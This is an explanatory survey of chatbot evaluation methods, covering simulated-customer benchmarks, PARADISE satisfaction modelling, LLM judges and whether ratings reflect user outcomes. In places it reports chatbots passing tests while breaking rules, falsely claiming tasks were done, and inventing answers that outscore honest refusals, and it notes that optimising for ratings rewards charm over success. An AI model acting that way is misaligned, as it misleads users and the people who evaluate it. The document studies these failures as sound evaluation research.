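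Users' goals can change during the conversation. A customer who asks for a Sunday flight may learn that it costs $200 more and settle for Monday, which counts as a success only if the chatbot is judged by the final request. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021) points out that users may change their goals in response to what the chatbot does, and that an expert may be content with a less detailed answer than a novice.

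Judging by the final request can reward a chatbot for its own mistakes, although it seems fairer. Yao and colleagues describe a chatbot giving wrong information, such as a wrong price, that could lead the customer to cancel or exchange something. If the airline's chatbot had invented the $200, it shouldn't get credit for booking Monday. An evaluator therefore has to record why the goal changed as well as what it changed to. Some tests now include this difficulty. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called UserBench, in which simulated users begin with vague goals and reveal their preferences gradually.

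Some conversations have no task. Fellows and colleagues separate chatbots that help users complete goals from those meant for conversation itself. An evaluator would have to invent a goal to calculate a success rate for the second kind. Even an airline's logs contain conversations without a task. If another 15 people in the example open the chat by accident and close it again, containment rises from 80% to 83% and the resolution rate falls from 45% to 39%, although the chatbot has served its customers exactly as before.

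### Time and number of turns

The length of a conversation and the number of turns in it measure efficiency, but they mean little without knowing whether the user completed the task. A 30-second conversation may have ended because the customer quickly succeeded or because they lost patience. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues found that only one of the 65 studies they reviewed counted the steps needed to finish a task.

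Evaluators can combine time and result by dividing the total time by the number of solved requests. Suppose the airline's old chatbot takes four minutes per conversation and solves 45 out of 100 requests, while a new one takes five minutes and solves 60. The new chatbot is slower per conversation but takes 8.3 minutes per solved request, compared with 8.9 for the old one.

Averaging only the successful conversations is riskier. If the new chatbot solves difficult requests that the old one couldn't, its average time may rise even if it is faster on every request that both can solve. The airline should compare times on the same requests. The differences can be large. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a test of customer-service chatbots, some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy.

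The number of turns depends partly on how people write, since one customer puts a whole request into one message and another spreads it over five. It also depends on what the chatbot is for. A tutoring chatbot can save several turns by giving away the solution. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, seven of the 16 users whose first message was incomplete mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. A medical chatbot designed to minimize turns would lose that information.

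### What a chatbot can do and what its users achieve

The medical study compared language models alone with people randomly assigned to use a model or their usual sources. Doctors supplied the preset answers. Three of them revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists. A participant got credit for naming at least one condition on the combined list, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

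The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a chatbot. There were five courses of action, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. (Some researchers correct success rates for chance with a statistic called kappa.)

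About 26 percentage points of the gap for conditions arose before the advice reached the user, because the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of their conversations with people. At least 34 points arose afterwards, though this figure is approximate because a user could also name a condition that the model had never mentioned.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

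The model also caused some of the failures. When two people sent it very similar messages about the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A developer who measured only what users achieved would not know whether to improve the model's medical knowledge or the way it talks to people. Here, raising the models' score for identifying conditions from 94.9% to 100% could have helped users only slightly. Measuring only the models would have hidden the users' poor results. On some topics, the models answered more than 80% of medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer. Without the control group, the study would not have shown that people did at least as well with their usual sources as with the models.

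### Tests with simulated customers

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to simulate the customer. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In each task, the simulated customer gets hidden instructions that say who they are, what they want and what they prefer. The chatbot gets the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the chatbot's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as the size of a refund. The chatbot passes only if both checks succeed. Because the conversation can go in any direction, the researchers had to write instructions that allowed only one correct result.

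A pass doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could return a customer's order without asking for confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules, and still pass because the database ends up in the correct state.

They also wanted to know whether a chatbot would succeed every time it got the same request. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If a chatbot attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

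pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose a chatbot succeeds in four attempts out of five. Those five attempts form ten possible pairs, and in six of the pairs both attempts succeeded, so pass^2 is 60%, although the ordinary success rate is 80%.

The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have done some tasks nearly every time and failed others often. A company can plan for this more easily than for failures spread evenly across all requests, because it can send the difficult kinds of request to staff.

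Later tests are even stricter. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) presents Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which also grades the records a chatbot leaves behind and checks whether it can complete a task twenty times in a row. A chatbot with a 95% chance of success on each attempt would do so only about 36% of the time.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since extended it to phone calls and to a bank with 698 internal documents. These are the results it published in 2026:

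| Type of test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Text, with models that reason before they answer | About 85% |
| Text, without such reasoning | About 54% |
| Voice, in ideal conditions | 31–51% |
| Voice, with noise, accents and interruptions | 26–38% |
| Bank with internal documents, best model | About 25% |

On the phone, a single misheard letter in a name could stop the chatbot from identifying the customer, and every later step then failed. In the bank, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed only 40% of the tasks even when it received exactly the documents it needed, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) also reports that success in the bank fell sharply over repeated attempts. Newer models may do much better. Sierra has corrected wrong answers and ambiguities in the older tasks, so scores from 2024 and 2026 are not directly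 comparable.

### Simulated and real customers

Simulated customers tend to make tasks too easy for a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues had people and 31 language models play the customer in the same τ-bench tasks. The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, but the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the instructions for their role.

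The conversations also differed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to try another approach when something went wrong, whereas a person might complain. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) likewise found consistent differences between people and simulated users.

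Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that played the customer could raise a chatbot's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 shop tasks on which the chatbot had averaged 50% with simulated customers and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The chatbot succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants.

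That apparently close match hides errors in opposite directions. On tasks where the chatbot had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them. Regression to the mean could explain some of the first difference but not the second. The chatbot averaged about 68% across all the shop tasks with the same simulated customer, so chance should have pulled the second result up from 60% towards that average.

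A simulated customer can also hide differences between groups of users. The chatbot succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Real customers might make fewer of these mistakes than the participants did, because they don't have to remember what they want from an instruction sheet. Zhou and colleagues' participants were also playing a role, so neither study shows exactly how a chatbot would perform with customers whose own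 money was at stake.

Bean and colleagues found similar problems in their medical study, where they ran ten conversations with simulated patients for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas real people varied much more. How well simulated patients named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

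Telling simulated customers to be less polite is not enough to make them realistic. Zhou and colleagues gave one model instructions based on their own findings. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the chatbots still rank in the same order.

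## Predicting satisfaction from the conversation

An airline has a log of every conversation with its chatbot but ratings from only a few customers. If something in the log predicts the ratings, the airline can estimate how satisfied everyone else was. Early predictors were formulas that used counts, such as the number of times a customer had to correct the chatbot. Many researchers now give the whole transcript to a language model and ask it for a satisfaction score.

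### How PARADISE works

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a way to choose between two chatbots that gave train times by phone. Agent A repeated the caller's details and asked for a yes or no. Agent B moved on to its next question and left the caller to object to any mistake. Earlier research had found that A succeeded more often but took about twice as long. That research offered no way to tell which difference mattered more, so Walker and colleagues used users' satisfaction to judge.

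They start with a table of the information that the caller and the chatbot have to exchange:

| Information | Possible values | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milan, Rome, Turin, Trento | Chatbot |
| Arrival city | Milan, Rome, Turin, Trento | Chatbot |
| Part of the day | Morning, evening | Chatbot |
| Departure time | 6 a.m., 8 a.m., 6 p.m., 8 p.m. | Caller |

Each caller gets a scenario with one correct set of values, such as an evening train from Turin to Milan that leaves at 8 p.m. Researchers compare the values exchanged in the call with the correct ones. At this stage they ignore how the conversation reached those values, so the same table of values works for chatbots with very different styles.

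The measure of success is kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match the scenario, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 if everything matches and 0 if the chatbot does no better than chance. To estimate P(E), researchers calculate each value's share of all the correct answers, square each share and add up the squares.

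Success is then weighed against the conversation's costs, which can be anything a designer wants to keep low, such as seconds, utterances or repairs (utterances used to correct a misunderstanding). In a sample conversation, A mishears Turin as Trento and needs 23 utterances, ten of them repairs. B also mishears the city but finishes in ten utterances. B's caller corrects the city and gives the time of day in one sentence, so that sentence counts as half a repair.

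Kappa and the costs have different units, so the next step converts each one into standard deviations from its average:

N(x) = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

The formula for performance adds credit for success and subtracts the costs:

performance = α × N(kappa) − w₁ × N(cost 1) − w₂ × N(cost 2) − …

To find the weights, researchers give users a satisfaction questionnaire after the conversation. They then use linear regression to find the weights that bring the formula's predictions closest to the users' answers.

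### The more successful chatbot loses

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data, which they based loosely on the earlier results. Each chatbot has 100 conversations, with four values to exchange in each. A gets 318 of the 400 values right and B gets 236. Chance agreement is 0.079 for both:

kappa for A = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777

kappa for B = (0.590 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

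Chance agreement is this low because the calculation pools all the values, as if someone guessing the departure city might answer "evening". Walker and colleagues point out that this inflates kappa. A guess between just morning and evening would be right half the time. They suggest an alternative, which is to calculate kappa separately for each row of the table and take the average. This gives about 0.70 for A and about 0.41 for B. A is still ahead, but kappas from two studies are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

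The researchers fit the weights to a smaller invented sample, with eight users per chatbot and satisfaction ratings from 1 to 6:

| Average | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repairs | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| N(kappa) | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| N(repairs) | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The number of utterances drops out of the formula because it rises and falls almost in step with repairs (their correlation is 0.91). That leaves

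performance = 0.40 × N(kappa) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

This accounts for 92% of the variation in satisfaction, a fit that real data would be unlikely to match. The average performance of each chatbot is

A: 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

B: 0.40 × (−0.24) − 0.78 × (−0.69) = 0.44

The difference is significant only at p < 0.07, which Walker and colleagues treat as a trend. Still, B scores higher despite being the less successful chatbot, because the formula's weights are based on user satisfaction. Six of A's eight users exchanged every value correctly, compared with four of B's, but A's six successful users gave an average rating of only 2.3, while B's four gave 5.5. These users cared a lot about how much trouble the call had been, and the formula reflects that.

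In the fitted formula, success has about half the weight of repairs, but it would need about 2.8 times their weight for A to win. A railway that mainly wanted passengers to catch the right train could reasonably weight success that heavily. Regression shows how satisfaction varied with success and repairs, but not whether satisfaction is the right goal for the railway.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether one correct answer is better than another. The researchers acknowledge that a chatbot that suggests a slow local train gets as much credit as one that finds an express.

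In this sample the railway learns little from the formula that the ratings don't already show, since users rated B higher, by 3.5 to 2.0. The formula becomes useful when the railway applies the weights to conversations that nobody rated, but only if the weights still predict satisfaction there.

### New chatbots and new users

Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other chatbots or tasks without caution, and recommended repeating the exercise across many of them to see which factors carried over. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) summarises a follow-up study that did this with 544 conversations and three spoken chatbots, one each for email, voice dialling and train times. The accuracy measure is R², the share of the variation in satisfaction that the formula accounts for. An R² of 0 means the formula does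 no better than predicting the average rating for everyone.

| Conversations used to fit the formula | Conversations used to test it | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of those with all three chatbots | The other 10% | 0.50 |
| Email | Train times | 0.55 |
| Email | Voice dialling | 0.36 |
| Novices | Experienced users of voice dialling | 0.04 |

The formula worked fairly well on other chatbots, but when fitted to novices it was almost useless for predicting the satisfaction of experienced users. Experienced users may dislike different things, such as having to go through instructions they already know. A company whose customers gradually get used to its chatbot would therefore have to refit the formula, even if the chatbot never changed.

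The strongest predictors can also stop applying when the technology changes. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* fitted a formula to conversations with the train chatbot and accounted for 55% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictor was how well the chatbot recognised speech, which doesn't apply to chatbots that people type to. Task success and elapsed time came next.

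Prediction was much less accurate for social conversation, where there is no task success to measure. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, studied about 32,000 rated conversations with Athena, a finalist in the Alexa Prize. Only about 20% of users gave a rating, so a good model could have estimated the missing ones. The best of six models reached an R² of 0.135, which the researchers considered too low for that purpose. Even compliments and complaints were almost unrelated to the rating, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07.

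The same researchers predicted conversation length far better, with an R² of 0.86, and suggested that length might be a more reliable measure of quality. But being easy to predict doesn't make length a valid measure of satisfaction. Its correlation with the ratings was only 0.134, so the two shared less than 2% of their variation.

The high R² may also be partly an artefact. The researchers converted counts into shares of the conversation to hide its length from the model. But a share of 13/41, one of their examples, can only come from a conversation with at least 41 exchanges, and a flexible model could learn to infer length from such fractions. A simple linear model, which couldn't easily do this, reached an R² of only 0.18 with the same information.

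### Predicting satisfaction turn by turn

A score for the whole conversation comes too late to improve it. If the airline's chatbot could detect after each turn that a customer was getting annoyed, it could change its approach or transfer them to a member of staff.

PARADISE can also score parts of a conversation. In the train example, A's way of correcting a wrong departure city scores −0.28 and B's scores 0.45. These scores use weights estimated from whole conversations, so they assume that people judge the parts in the same way as the whole. Walker and colleagues said this assumption still needed testing.

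Other researchers asked users to rate each turn. In one study that Deriu and colleagues describe, users did this by pressing a number from 1 to 5. It is hard to ask ordinary customers to do this, and it interrupts the conversation. Another team used only ratings of whole conversations and tried to predict them from short sequences of moves, such as a question followed by a confirmation. Their model chose the right satisfaction category 34.4% of the time, although it predicted task success with 94.7% accuracy.

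Schmitt and Ultes, whose work the survey also covers, had experts rather than users rate each exchange, and called the median of the experts' ratings Interaction Quality. They tested this measure on a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh, using laboratory participants who also rated each exchange. The experts' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the users'. A model trained on the experts' ratings predicted the users' ratings as well as one trained on the users' own ratings, both with a rank correlation of 0.67.

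Deriu and colleagues conclude that expert ratings are a good substitute for users' ratings. This is true for finding the worst moments in a conversation, but less so for judging how bad they were. In a related experiment, a model trained on experts' ratings identified the user's exact rating 34% of the time, averaged across the rating levels, compared with 50% for a model trained on users' ratings. An airline could use expert ratings to decide which conversations to inspect, but not to report what percentage of its customers were satisfied.

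### What a language model looks for

A developer can use a language model to score transcripts without fitting any weights, by giving it a paragraph of instructions. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) includes a typical prompt. The model is given only the transcript and told to rate the user's likely satisfaction from 1 to 5, considering whether the replies were relevant, the chatbot understood the user, the user probably reached their goal, the conversation was efficient and the tone was polite.

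These are mostly the factors used in PARADISE, but the model determines their weights. The weights may differ from users' preferences, and the developer can't inspect them as in a regression. Some researchers still fit regressions. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) uses them to predict satisfaction with a coding assistant and compares the predictions with a language model's judgement.

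Other instructions focus on the user's own words. In a scoring guide from *BoRP* (2026), strong praise earns a 5, a logical follow-up question earns a 4, and a user who expresses no view gets a neutral 3. Corrections and repeated questions lower the score. The airline customer who writes "Thank you very much" after a false confirmation would get a 5, which probably reflects their satisfaction at that moment but not after they reach the airport and learn the confirmation was false.

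The neutral 3 is the conventional score for a customer who expresses no view. Customers who close the window without commenting on the answer therefore get a 3 whether they found it perfect or were disgusted by it. If most customers write nothing after the last reply, the average will stay near 3 whatever they thought.

Models are reasonably good at finding explicit signals. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that GPT-4 recognised signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, praise or following the chatbot's advice, with 91.7% accuracy. Precision and recall were both around 73%, meaning about 73% of the signs it reported were real and it found about 73% of the real ones. Accuracy was higher because most messages contained no such sign. The three figures imply that about 15% did, so a program that always answered "none" would have been about 85% accurate.

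### Agreement with outside readers

Many of the "satisfaction" ratings that researchers use to train and test predictors come from people who never used the chatbot. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 hired annotators read conversations and rated the user's satisfaction. They had to base each rating on the conversation up to that point, before considering the user's next message. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (2020) describes similar work on a voice assistant. Its guide gives the lowest rating to "Sorry, I'm not sure" as an answer to whether bacon is bad for you. Most users would probably agree, but the annotators were rating the quality of the reply rather than the user's satisfaction.

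In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 people brought their own questions to 25 others, who searched the web and answered as if they were a chatbot. The users rated each turn and the whole conversation, and outside annotators later did the same, discussing and revising their ratings until they reached a consensus. The annotators' ratings were somewhat consistent with the users' but also differed considerably, so agreement among annotators doesn't show that they agree with the user.

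Language models can closely match outside readers' ratings of user satisfaction. In the experiment by Bodhwani and colleagues, two models' satisfaction ratings had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with those of the three human readers, about as high as the correlation between the readers themselves (0.85). Like the readers' ratings, the models' ratings were a poor guide to whether the chatbot had done its job. All 25 chatbots in the wider test scored higher on model-rated satisfaction than on success.

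A model's judgments can match readers' judgments more often than readers' judgments match each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and judged which chatbot the user would find more satisfying. The two gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, while two model judges matched the human answers 59.0% of the time on average. People answered "about the same" 22% of the time, which the models rarely did. Without these ties, agreement was 65.1% between people and 76.3% between models and people.

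This doesn't make the models better judges of satisfaction. A model whose choices are close to the readers' typical view will disagree with a reader only when that reader's view is unusual, while two readers will disagree when either has an unusual view. The typical view may still differ from the user's.

### A study of satisfaction without the users

In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 378 conversations from two public collections to study whether users were satisfied with chatbots that helped them write software. The users had left no satisfaction ratings, so in place of their opinions the researchers used scores from 1 to 5 that a DeepSeek model gave each conversation. Average "human satisfaction" was highest for database questions, at 3.99, and lowest for fixing configuration problems, at 2.69. It also fell as conversations got longer.

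Two experts and two graduate students checked a fifth of the data, and their ratings matched the model's in more than 87% of cases. The original users took no part, so the check shows that people with software experience mostly agreed with the model about how the conversations had gone. The paper's results are best read as estimates of how such people would rate the conversations. The 87% also includes agreement by chance, which kappa would have corrected for.

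Longer conversations scored lower partly because of how satisfaction was measured. The researchers took their scoring criteria from a standard for judging the quality of replies, and also treated corrections and words such as "no" and "don't" as signs of dissatisfaction. Longer conversations contained more debugging and so more corrections, which would lower the score even if users were content to solve the problem step by step. A programmer who writes "don't use a loop" may also just be giving an instruction.

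Zhang and colleagues ran another test in which students gave 112 conversations an overall score. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tended to give higher scores than the students. Zhang and colleagues describe this as overestimating human satisfaction, but the students were again annotators. The researchers list relying on models as a limitation and suggest it may miss signs such as users abandoning the conversation.

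### Agreement with the users themselves

Predictions are less accurate when checked against users' own reports. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) examines a tool that writes personalised research reports. For each output that a user had disliked, the researchers picked two that the same user had liked, one of them as similar in style as possible. Four language models then predicted whether the user had liked each one. The models had the same background material as the user and six worked examples, but did no better than always answering "liked", which is right two-thirds of the time.

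The matching deliberately made this test hard, because a model couldn't rely on style alone. Satisfaction may be easier to predict in customer service, where unhappy customers often complain openly. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had GPT-4.1 read 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods company. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' own ratings, in a sample of 385. The study comes from Dimension Labs, which has an interest in a good result because its commercial platform did the scoring.

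In 83 conversations, more than a fifth of that sample, the model's rating differed from the customer's by at least two points on the five-point scale. Leaving these out raises the correlation to 0.914, but removing the worst disagreements will always raise it. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that the higher figure validates nothing unless the model can identify such cases in advance, which they haven't tested.

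They also asked the model to score the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort separately. Adding these scores didn't improve the prediction of the customer's rating, and they were strongly correlated with one another (0.84 to 0.94 in absolute value). A company that treats them as separate measurements may be measuring the same general impression four times.

### A personalised benchmark

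Two people can rate the same reply differently because they want different things or because one of them rarely gives a 5. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) presents a model meant to predict a particular person's rating using that person's past ratings.

The data come from 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, who planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with a chatbot. After each of their 1,833 conversations, they rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. They rated 8,060 replies in total, with an average of 4.23. When they rated a reply 3 or lower, as they did for 1,261 replies, they also chose a reason, such as too little detail.

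To predict someone's ratings of travel advice, for example, the model first reads their rated conversations about the other three subjects. It writes a summary of how generously the person rates and what raises a reply from a 3 to a 4 or from a 4 to a 5. After the model scores the new replies, a further step adjusts the scores to match the spread of the person's earlier ratings.

The researchers tested this on 6,474 replies rated by 90 people. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here for finding replies rated 3 or less:

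| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Language models without the person's history | 0.13–0.21 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Copying the rating of the person's most similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with a summary of the person's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The history helps a lot, but a correlation of 0.36 still accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. Copying an old rating does nearly as well, which suggests that the gain comes more from knowing how generously a person rates than from judging the new reply. The summary is more clearly useful for finding dissatisfaction.

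About 16% of replies had a rating of 3 or less, so a program that labelled every reply as dissatisfying would get an F1 of about 0.27. Most of the models that didn't use the person's history did no better than that. With a stronger language model, GPT-5.4-mini, the personalised method reached a correlation of 0.42 and an F1 of 0.42, though only on a subset of 20 people.

Wang and colleagues then used their original model as a fixed judge to compare newer chatbots. Each chatbot wrote a new reply at 300 points in the old conversations, and the judge predicted how the original user, who never saw the reply, would have rated it. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked highest, ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

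Averaging over 300 replies reduces the judge's random errors, but not errors that all point the same way. If the judge rates long, detailed plans higher than users do, its scores will favour the chatbots that write them, however many replies are averaged. The researchers recommend the benchmark for screening chatbots before a study with people, not as a replacement for one.

### Silent users

Most disappointed users don't say so. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how well disappointment can be detected from a user's next message. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 messages studied, 17.8% came directly after such a reply.

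Each program ranked the messages from most to least suspicious. The score is roughly the share of flagged messages that were correct, averaged as the program moves down its list, and a random order would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone but about 20% when also given the chatbot's reply, apparently because it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as annoyance. A much smaller model trained on the data scored 33%, but it scored 32% from the chatbot's reply without the user's message, so the user's message barely improved its score.

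Comparing a message with the user's previous one sometimes helped predict satisfaction. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it used both messages. In one conversation, the user asked for an Instagram profile for an Apple Watch shop, got one and answered only "SHORTER". That reply is easier to recognise as a complaint when compared with the fuller request before it.

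This test also misses the most dissatisfied users, who give up after a bad reply and so send no next message to classify. Long conversations provide more evidence. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) annotated 109 conversations and found that in the later turns of long ones, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the chatbot. But using this feedback to improve a model's replies produced mixed results, and people who stay for many turns may differ from those who leave after one.

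Predictions for customers who leave no rating are therefore hard to check. At the company that Hong and Potteiger studied, customers rated only 537 of the 8,880 conversations. Hong and Potteiger report an average satisfaction of 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for all of them, and conclude that the survey overstated satisfaction. That may be true, but the gap may partly reflect the type of contact. At least 432 of the 537 rated conversations were chats, while the full set mixes chats with phone calls. The model may also make different mistakes about customers who write little, and nobody has their ratings to compare with its predictions.

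An airline can get around this with a random follow-up survey, as it can for star ratings, and use the model's scores to refine the result:

estimated satisfaction = average rating in the sample + b × (average model score for everyone − average model score in the sample)

Here b is how much customers' ratings rise, on average, when the model's score rises by one point. Suppose the sampled customers give an average rating of 3.5, the model's average score is 3.9 for them and 3.7 for everyone, and b is 0.5. The sample contained slightly better conversations than usual, so the estimate falls to 3.4. If the model's scores are always too high by the same amount, the error cancels out.

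The saving depends on r, the correlation between the model's scores and the customers' ratings. With scores for a very large number of conversations, the airline needs about 1 − r² times as many ratings for the same precision. Instead of 100 ratings, it would need 58 at the correlation of 0.65 that Hong and Potteiger found, or 87 at the 0.36 from the personalised benchmark.

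## Whether high ratings mean that users are better off

An airline that releases whichever chatbot gets the highest ratings assumes that this chatbot also serves its customers best. It can test this by checking the bookings a week later to see whether higher ratings go with better results. It needs a measure of results other than the customer's opinion at the end of the chat, because otherwise it is only comparing one opinion with another.

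If ratings had a correlation of 0.2 with results, they would account for only 4% of the variation in results. A correlation that weak can still reveal a trend across thousands of customers, but it is little help in telling whether a particular customer got the right flight.

Even a strong correlation among the users of one chatbot doesn't show that ratings are a good way to choose between two chatbots. Suppose 100 customers use each version of the airline's chatbot and rate it from 1 to 7:

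| Version | Bookings moved | Average rating if moved | Average rating if not moved | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| New | 50 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

With both versions, customers gave higher ratings when the chatbot moved their bookings. But the new version got higher ratings overall while moving fewer bookings, perhaps because it is more charming when it fails to move a booking.

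High ratings are less likely to mean that users are better off if developers have optimised the chatbot for ratings. A chatbot can earn a better rating by solving more problems or by being more pleasant. If pleasantness is easier to improve, repeatedly picking the best-rated version will mostly make the chatbot more pleasant. Ratings may have been a good guide before developers tried to raise them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

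### Satisfaction and success with ordinary software

Researchers have compared satisfaction with performance for much longer in ordinary software than in chatbots. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the raw data behind 386 papers and received 73 usable sets. The studies' tasks ranged from pointing at objects with a mouse to planning routes. In the 39 studies that measured both satisfaction and effectiveness, which usually meant making few errors or completing the task, the average correlation between the two was only 0.164. At that level, satisfaction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness.

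The relationship was weak but fairly consistent, since the correlation was positive in 86% of those studies. People also tended to prefer the interfaces they did better with. Error rates were about 13% with the preferred interfaces and 18% with the others.

Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found a much closer relationship. They collected data from 90 usability tests, mostly run by companies, in which people did everyday jobs such as filing an expense report or putting paper in a printer. Satisfaction ratings given straight after each task had a correlation of 0.51 with task completion, compared with 0.24 for a single rating of the product at the end of the test.

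Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from when people gave their ratings. Many of the ratings that Hornbæk and Law analysed seem to have been given at the end of a test, and the two papers' results for such ratings are close. Sauro and Lewis suggest that people asked about the last task think about that task, whereas people asked about the whole product also consider the brand, their past use and customer support. The kinds of study also differed. Almost all the company tests recorded task completion, compared with about a fifth of the studies in the earlier analysis.

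The 0.51 is also an average of seven ways of doing the calculation. Taking every attempt at every task separately gives 0.42, which is the better guide to whether one person's rating shows that their own attempt succeeded. Averaging all users' results for each task first gives 0.68, because differences in how generously people rate largely cancel out. This figure is the better guide to whether ratings show which tasks cause trouble.

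Nearly all the company tests involved a single product, so these correlations don't show whether the better-rated of two products is more effective. The tests may also overstate how well ratings track success, because users can easily check the results of some tasks, such as putting paper in a printer. Sauro and Lewis point out that people may not notice errors in the finished result, and the airline customer with a false confirmation has this problem.

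### True answers, invented answers and refusals

The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. In the experiments with simulated or role-playing customers described earlier, satisfaction and reported success were almost unrelated to what the database recorded. But in the Turkish questionnaire study, people who knew they had failed gave lower ratings than other participants.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment that compared how satisfied people were with genuine answers, hallucinations (answers the chatbot made up) and refusals. When a chatbot sometimes refused, people were most satisfied with the genuine answers, less satisfied with the hallucinations and least satisfied with the refusals.

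The ratings therefore partly followed accuracy. But an invented answer got higher ratings than an admission that the chatbot couldn't answer, and the invented answer can do more harm. Unlike a customer who gets no answer about the luggage allowance, one who gets a false answer doesn't know to ask someone else and may discover the error at the check-in desk.

Explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them, at least when refusals were rare. Average satisfaction was still slightly lower than with a chatbot that never refused. A developer who chose between versions by ratings alone would have a reason to remove the refusals.

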